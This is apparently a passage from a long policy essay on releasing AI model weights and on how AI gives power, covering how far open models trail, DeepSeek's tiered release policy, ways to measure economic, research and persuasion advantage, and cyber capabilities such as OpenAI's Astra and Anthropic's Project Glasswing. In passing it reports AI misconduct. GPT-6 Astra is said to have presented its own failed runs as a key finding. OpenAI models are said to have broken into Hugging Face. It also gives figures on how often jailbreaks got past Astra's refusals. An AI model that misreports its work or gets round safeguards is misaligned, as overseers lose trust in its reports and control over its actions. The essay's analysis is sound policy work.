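Ding and Forethought both think of power as economic growth, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether a short lead matters. Ding thinks a rival can make up a delay of months by adopting the technology more widely. In Forethought's scenario, the delay could decide the outcome because the rival goes through the same rapid growth, but later. Publishing a model would shorten the rival's delay in software but do little to shorten its delay in building the factories, power stations and robots that the software directs.

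### How far open models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He takes an open model's score, finds the first publicly available hosted model that reached it, and counts the days between the two. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

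When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open model. Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. He adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so three months is a minimum estimate of the lead once secret models are counted.

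Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch reported this in October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our* (2026), testers had models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges, and K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

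K3.1 Pro was therefore four to five months behind in hacking when its weights came out, but only about two months behind in general ability. If this pattern lasts, an open model could nearly match the best hosted models at ordinary work while remaining some way behind them in the skills that developers test for misuse. A release rule based on hacking would then hinder the spread of economic power less than the general figures suggest.

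Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task the best closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a closed model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, an open model would do so at tasks that take about seven. Mozilla also finds that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Raschka's figures show little sign of such steady progress.

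All these estimates depend on which tests are used. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set for all models is a mistake. For instance, open and closed models may both score close to 100 percent on an old test, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### The gap after a misuse line

Suppose that the best hosted model gains 14 points a year on a general index, and that open models trail by three months. The gap is then 3.5 points (14 × 0.25). Now suppose that every open developer reaches a misuse line and stops publishing better models, while hosted models keep improving. The gap becomes:

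gap in points = yearly progress × (original lag + years since the stop)

After one year the gap is 17.5 points (14 × 1.25), or 15 months of progress. After two years it is 31.5 points, or 27 months. The original lag soon hardly matters, since a starting lag of six months instead of three would add only 3.5 points to each figure.

The example simplifies a great deal:

- It assumes steady progress, but models arrive in jumps. Mozilla gives a gap of five points on Epoch's index on September 1 and an average of eight points, which Epoch equates to about four months. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months.
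- All open developers stop at once, at exactly their current level.
- Hosted models improve at the same rate with or without open competitors, and nobody improves an open model after its release. In practice users fine-tune models and build better tools around them.
- A misuse line applies to biology or hacking, while the index measures general ability. Removing a dangerous skill might let an otherwise strong model through.
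- A point on the index isn't a unit of power. The largest investors would have an advantage even with a gap of zero, because they can run more copies.

Faster progress would make the gap more serious without adding months to it. If hosted models began to gain 28 points a year when open releases stopped, they would be 31.5 points ahead of open models after a year. The open models would still match hosted ones from 15 months earlier, but a competitor improving at the old rate would need 27 months to gain those 31.5 points.

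A gap of 15 months would matter more on some accounts of power than on others. On Ding's account, it could be only a nuisance, since many firms will take longer than that to make good use of the models they already have. On Kokotajlo's, it would be alarming if the world were changing 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, because 15 months would then bring as much progress as 125 years at the old pace.

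### DeepSeek's moving tiers

If the misuse line is fixed, the gap grows for as long as hosted models improve. A developer could instead set the line relative to other models, as DeepSeek did in its December policy. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the policy summary disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after publication, though readers had saved copies.

DeepSeek approves hosted access and the publication of weights separately. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) explains that a model gets a separate grade in each of the policy's four risk areas and that overall rankings don't count.

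The policy rates a model L1 if it is weaker than the best open model in that area, L2 if it is at least as strong as that model but behind the leading hosted ones, and L3 if it is at least as strong as the leading hosted ones. L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis, which examines how close a model comes to an unacceptable danger. For L3 models, DeepSeek must also keep an internal record of the safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

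*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) says that for an L2 release, DeepSeek must also put safeguards in place, prefer those that keep working after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says that the ethics committee, which must approve L2 and L3 releases, has at least seven members from management and from teams including security, legal, policy and product. The committee can choose to invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

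To see how the tiers relate to power, suppose the best open model scores 60 in hacking and the best hosted model scores 80.

| DeepSeek's new model | Tier | Gap between open and hosted models if DeepSeek publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | 20 points, as before |
| 70 | L2 | 10 points |
| 82 | L3 | None; the open model is 2 points ahead |

DeepSeek's tiers make a release easiest to approve when it does nothing to narrow the gap with the best hosted models, and hardest when it closes that gap. According to 赵, the policy is meant to manage the risks of publishing weights while preserving the value of openness, and doesn't treat openness itself as a risk. DeepSeek didn't design the tiers to protect anybody's lead. The order makes sense for managing risk, because releasing the weights of a model as strong as the best hosted ones could give attackers capabilities they have never had without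 filters and monitoring.

DeepSeek sees less dependence on any single provider as one benefit of openness, which is partly a point about power. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy weighs misuse against the help that open models give to defenders, but the reported criteria do not count ending a monopoly as a benefit to weigh against misuse.

A model's tier can change while the model stays the same. If another company published a model scoring 75, DeepSeek's 70 would fall from L2 to L1. If the best hosted model rose to 95, its 82 would fall from L3 to L2. DeepSeek could therefore hold a model back for a few months and face easier conditions later. If every open developer waited until its models were six months behind the hosted ones, the gap in the earlier example would settle at seven points instead of growing by 14 a year. (The licence limit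 in the US AI Diffusion Rule moved in a similar way.)

The red lines are the part of the policy that could permanently stop releases. They come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 观察者网 reports that they depend on where a model would run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. None of these depends directly on how good competitors' models are. If a DeepSeek model came too close to a red line, waiting for hosted models to improve wouldn't make it releasable unless it also fell below the best open model.

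An L1 model doesn't need a red-line analysis, so if a less careful company published a model beyond the red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one much more easily under its rules. Publication wouldn't be automatic, because DeepSeek still does its usual assessment and, according to 程, records how much a release adds to the danger both by itself and cumulatively. If every open developer followed the same policy, none could go beyond the red lines first, and the best open models would stop just short of them while hosted models kept advancing.

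Two of the four areas also cover capabilities that confer power. Manipulation includes influencing large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of control includes a model's ability to improve itself or to create and improve other AI systems. A DeepSeek model as good at AI research as the best hosted ones could therefore be rated L3, even if it couldn't help a terrorist. No area covers office work, so a model could match the best hosted ones at accounting or legal drafting and still be rated L1 in every area. Programming is harder to separate from hacking because the two share many skills. Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce their most advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which might let them keep publishing models that are strong at other work.

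DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 notes that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less so for an open one, because users can change an open model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

The tiers also depend heavily on DeepSeek's own judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that they are based on expert assessment rather than fixed numerical limits, and that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. Outsiders could guess a model's tier by comparing its published scores with those of other models, but they couldn't check whether an L3 model had a large enough safety margin, or whether DeepSeek had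 kept it private for commercial reasons.

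## Whether economic and political advantage can be measured before release

A release rule like DeepSeek's needs tests that a developer can run before it releases a model. Developers have many such tests for biology and hacking. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI can do paid work, speed up AI research and change people's political views. Their results give a fair idea of what a model can do, but a much poorer idea of how much advantage it would give its owner over others.

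### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests models on 1,320 tasks that experienced workers wrote from their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. The tasks cover 44 occupations from the largest sectors of the US economy. Other experts compare a model's answer with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 did so on about 71 percent.

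GDPval gives the model complete instructions and all the files it needs, whereas much of the difficulty of a real job lies in finding out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is stricter. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production, and asks whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5 percent of them, or six projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7 percent, though it had matched or beaten professionals on about 39 percent of GDPval's tasks. Both tests claim to measure economically useful work, and they gave answers more than 20 times apart for the same model. (Models have improved a great deal since, so neither figure is a guide to late 2026.)

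What a benchmark can measure also depends on which occupations it covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that GDPval's designers were wrong to pick fields by their share of output, because the best models will have most of their effect in a few areas. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI self-improvement. These areas are closer to a list of capabilities that confer power than those in any other work benchmark. But GDPx deliberately leaves out government, so it does not test routine administration, which AI would have to do well before a ruler could do without officials.

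*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test based on the regular work of the researchers' employer, Epoch AI. The tasks include designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The researchers grade a model's output as they would an employee's, and a score of 100 percent means that they would be happy to hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

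At 65 percent, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) made a new comparison of those two models and four others in November. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

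It is hard to predict from such scores when AI will take over a job, because a task is worth handing over only when nearly all of it is right. If a model gets each part of a ten-part task right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets the whole task right about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). At 99 percent per part, that rises to about 90 percent. A small improvement could therefore make a whole class of work automatable. This has already happened with basic chart-making at Epoch, which now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

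Accuracy scores also don't measure speed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes per task. In 24 hours, one copy of Astra would successfully complete about 26 such tasks and one copy of Sol about 13, so the owner's output would double even though the score rose by only seven points.

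### Trials with real workers

Benchmarks leave out the person who uses the model, and including that person can reverse the result. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but with AI they took 19 percent longer. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

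The models of that time did well on programming benchmarks, which measure only whether code works. The programmers had to explain the task to the model, wait for its output, and correct code that didn't meet their projects' standards. They also knew the projects well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

Newer models probably do speed programmers up, according to later data in METR's (2026) February progress report. Programmers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though chance could explain either result. METR also found that its method was becoming less reliable. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI was most useful, and probably underestimated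 the benefit.

A trial like this takes months, so developers have usually released a better model by the time it ends. Asking people is quicker, but the first trial showed how wrong their answers can be. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question used in another of its surveys and how long people spent answering it.

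### Research speed inside AI companies

Automated AI research is easier to track than most capabilities that confer power because it happens inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic argued in a text reposted by 53AI that only direct evidence from within those companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that public benchmarks can't.

METR obtained some of that evidence between August and October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure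 were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of this estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

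METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But it found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

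Outsiders can't check the main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the company's forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive for a company, but it means that developers have the most reason to withhold the best evidence of a lead.

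The public and private versions of a company's disclosure can differ in ways that matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and said it was plausible that the speedup had already exceeded two. By November, Anthropic had declared its automated-research threshold met.

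Public benchmark scores would have given outsiders less warning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Even well-informed people underestimated it. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

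OpenAI measures similar things internally. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers spending on AI agents, how researchers divide their time, the experiments they run, the lines of code they change and the company's scores on a capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

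These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate may barely change while the agents become much more useful. Counting lines of code, by contrast, can overstate the gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 55 percent of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Line counts also don't measure whether researchers have more good ideas.

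### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion is one of the easiest capabilities to test on people. Researchers can ask people for their opinions, randomly assign some of them to talk with an AI system, and ask everyone again afterwards. OpenAI nonetheless dropped persuasion from its safety framework, partly because it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm.

The largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive combination moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point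 scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

The researchers trained a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, to persuade, and it became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Testing the model as its developer released it would not have revealed this. Developers who want to know how persuasive an open model could become would have to train a copy to persuade, much as OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss for biology and hacking.

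A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same month, tested persuasion in conditions closer to a real election. Two months before the 2024 US presidential vote, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, with about 3,600 people in all, the model moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

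These effects are large compared with those of political advertisements, but they are far from enough to show that AI could win an election. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and most voters wouldn't spend several minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Someone whose rating of a candidate rises by four points may still vote for the other one. The opposing campaign can also use AI to persuade voters.

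An AI system's political influence may depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is. Suppose that a system changes the vote of one in 20 people it talks to at length, and that 40 percent of these changes last until election day. A campaign that reaches 2 percent of voters gains 0.04 percent of the vote (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4). A company that does the same through an assistant that half of voters already use gains 1 percent, enough to decide a close election. The model could be identical in both cases. The company's advantage comes from its users, and downloading the weights doesn't give anyone access to them.

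### Perplexity as a limit on general ability

Developers could try to measure and limit general ability instead of testing research, work and persuasion separately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in a November 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He suggested that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and agree on common limits. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

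Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The two measures are related as follows:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

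A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once this loss fell to about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. That change looks small for such a difference in ability, so a limit based on this loss would have to be very precise.

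Pachocki wants the limits so that safety work can keep up. A limit that every leading company obeyed could also stop one of them from pulling far ahead, without anyone having to work out which capabilities confer power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. Companies could also change the loss without changing the model's ability much, by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

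Figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces from Kaplan's article show how much loss can miss:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked the release of GPT-4.5 while allowing the release of o3, which is more capable.

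Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each measures on its own private code; they can compare only the slopes of the curves. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject mentions.

Open models provide a rough test of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Companies that couldn't improve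 pretraining might also put more effort into later training, so that the limit slowed them even less.

A perplexity limit has a practical advantage for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads a model can measure its perplexity. But users can also train the model with reinforcement learning, so a published model within the limit could become considerably more capable without breaking it.

### Why advantage resists a test of the weights

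Work scores, persuasion trials and perplexity measure a model, though the results depend partly on the people testing it. An owner's advantage also depends on factors outside the model's weights.

The most obvious difference between a model's users is computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. If one copy completes 26 office tasks a day, a company running 100,000 copies completes 2.6 million and a small firm running ten completes 260. Testing a single copy cannot measure this difference.

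Even a model owner with plenty of chips has to reorganise its work before the model makes much difference. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how firms that adopt a technology such as electricity or computing must redesign jobs, retrain people and build new systems around it. This takes labour and money, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as an investment.

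If a firm with 100 workers producing 100 units a day takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its work around AI, output per worker appears to fall by 10 percent, although the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 130 units a day. Productivity appears to leap because nobody counted the two years of preparation as an input. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J. When three economists corrected US figures for hidden investment connected with software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than official statistics suggested.

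The delay is a serious problem for a release rule, because a developer could find no sign of economic advantage in the statistics and publish or withhold a model years before the effect became visible. Revenue appears sooner. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But a model earns revenue only once customers are using it, and a company that keeps its best model for its own use may earn nothing from it directly.

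The advantage a model gives also depends on what competitors release. If a competitor releases an equally good model a week later, the advantage could disappear even though the first model hasn't changed. The developer can't test competitors' private models to predict this.

The user's aims are harder still to test. The same skill at sorting financial records can help a tax office find fraud or a ruler find the opposition's donors. A test can show whether a model refuses the second request, but people can train refusals out of an open model.

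### How different biology really is

Someone who favours testing for power could reply that tests for biological misuse have the same weakness. Developers test whether a model answers virology questions, finds faults in laboratory protocols or helps volunteers write better plans. They infer the danger from these results, and none of them measures how many people would die if the model were released. In Active Site's trial, models that did well on such tests gave novices no clear advantage in completing the main series of laboratory tasks. METR found a similar gap between test scores and practical results with programmers. The number of deaths would also depend on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to make a plague and how well companies screen orders for DNA.

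Biological risk probably can't be measured exactly, and power can probably be measured to some extent, but getting from a test result to a real-world effect takes fewer steps in biology. One attacker with one copy of a model might be enough to cause harm, so a tester can study a single user with ordinary equipment. To infer an economic advantage, a tester would have to predict how thousands of firms and several governments would behave over years.

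Automated research falls between the two. Any speedup from a better model happens inside one company, which knows its own staff, chips and results. Companies also usually use a model internally before releasing it, so they can measure much of its effect by then. METR's work shows that outsiders can do this too, if a company gives them access.

### Measures a release rule could use

Research speed is therefore the best candidate. Before publishing a model, a developer could have researchers and agents work on a fixed set of AI research projects with the new model, then repeat the work with the best open model already available. The difference would be the marginal gain in research ability. The developer should run the test at several levels of computing power, because a laboratory with more chips could get more out of the same weights. It would also need to look for gains short of full automation.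 METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before that point.

Outside evaluators would have to see the results, since a company could gain from either a high or a low estimate of the advantage a model confers. A low estimate might help an open-weight developer win approval for a release, while a high one might give a company that prefers to host its models a publicly acceptable reason to withhold the weights.

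Tests of paid work would be more useful if they reported both the share of work that a client would accept and the cost of each accepted piece. A government could then estimate how much work an owner could do with a given number of chips. Epoch's test is a good start because it has a clear standard for handing over a task, but it covers only one small research institute, and someone would have to build similar tests for ministries, banks and factories.

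For persuasion, a developer could train a copy of the model to persuade, test it in a randomised trial of a few thousand people, and survey them again a month later. The trial would cost little compared with training a leading model. Regulators could combine the measured effect per conversation with an estimate of how many people the model's owner can reach. A limit based on perplexity would be too easy to get around, but developers could run the slower tests when perplexity falls sharply.

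Low scores would be easier to act on than high ones. A model that finishes few whole projects and doesn't speed up research is unlikely to give anyone a large advantage, so its developer could base the release decision on misuse alone. The right response to a high score isn't obvious, because withholding the weights leaves the advantage with the developer, while publishing them gives it to everyone with enough chips, including governments the developer fears. Better measurement would show how much that choice matters, but the developer would still have to decide whose advantage worried it more.

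## Cyber offence as misuse and as state power

Hacking is the one capability that developers already test for as a misuse risk and governments already use to exert power. Criminals want it for theft and extortion, states for spying and sabotage. A limit that a developer sets with criminals in mind therefore also changes what states can do, intentionally or not.

### Three uses of the same flaw

Large programs contain mistakes that their makers haven't noticed, and some of these let an outsider read files or take over a computer. Such a flaw is called a *zero-day*, because the maker has had no days to fix it. A working method of using a flaw is called an *exploit*. A criminal with an exploit can rob anyone who runs the program. An intelligence agency can use the same exploit to read a foreign minister's email, or to get into a power grid it may want to switch off in a war. If the maker repairs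 the flaw, the exploit stops working on every computer whose owner installs the repair.

Unlike a tank, an exploit may stop working once the enemy learns that it exists. When defenders find and repair flaws, they take weapons away from spies as well as thieves.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking ability of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to the model's general strength in coding. A developer that withholds such a model because it can hack therefore also withholds its excellent coding ability.

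### OpenAI's Critical finding

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
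- Given only a general goal, it can invent a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack.

States can already do both with teams of skilled people. A Critical model would let someone do it without the team.

OpenAI was already being careful because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. It then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7 it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Its framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. By OpenAI's estimate, the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

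On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level. The model had a perfect score on a test of building exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. While working on it, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had the model attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It got past the barrier between the browser and the rest of the computer and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's limited rights and gained full control.

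OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards good enough to release the model, which went on sale as GPT-6 Astra. Under the plan announced that day, the public would get a version that refuses advanced hacking work. A small group of testers would get the full ability first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

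In tests using people's jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. The highest misuse level in its framework thus determined who could use the ability and under what supervision, but didn't prevent anyone at OpenAI from having it.

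### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already faced the same problem and was more restrictive. It announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but didn't offer it to the public. Its Project Glasswing instead gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix its vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. The named partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, most of them unnamed, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

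A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains why the model stayed restricted. Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and possibly causing severe harm. It expected other companies to build equally capable models soon. It meant the restriction to be temporary and planned a general release once its safeguards improved.

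The partners with their own engineers found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. By May 22, people had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14 percent). Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the results odd and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing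 Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. The backlog had grown since September, with nearly 12,000 new findings and only 15 new fixes. Comparing fixes with all findings is too harsh, because most of the findings are possible flaws that a model flagged and no one has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. The 217 fixes are about 4 percent of that number, which is still poor. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger covers only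 open-source projects, so outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly repaired in their own products.

Anthropic gradually widened access. It invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. By October it had merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, as Drew Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

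The first partners included several of the world's richest technology companies, among them the three that control most AI computing capacity. They received the model for defensive work, and choosing them made sense because billions of people use their software. But restricting access to prevent misuse also gave the best programming model of its time to companies that were already powerful and kept it from their smaller competitors.

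### Governments with access

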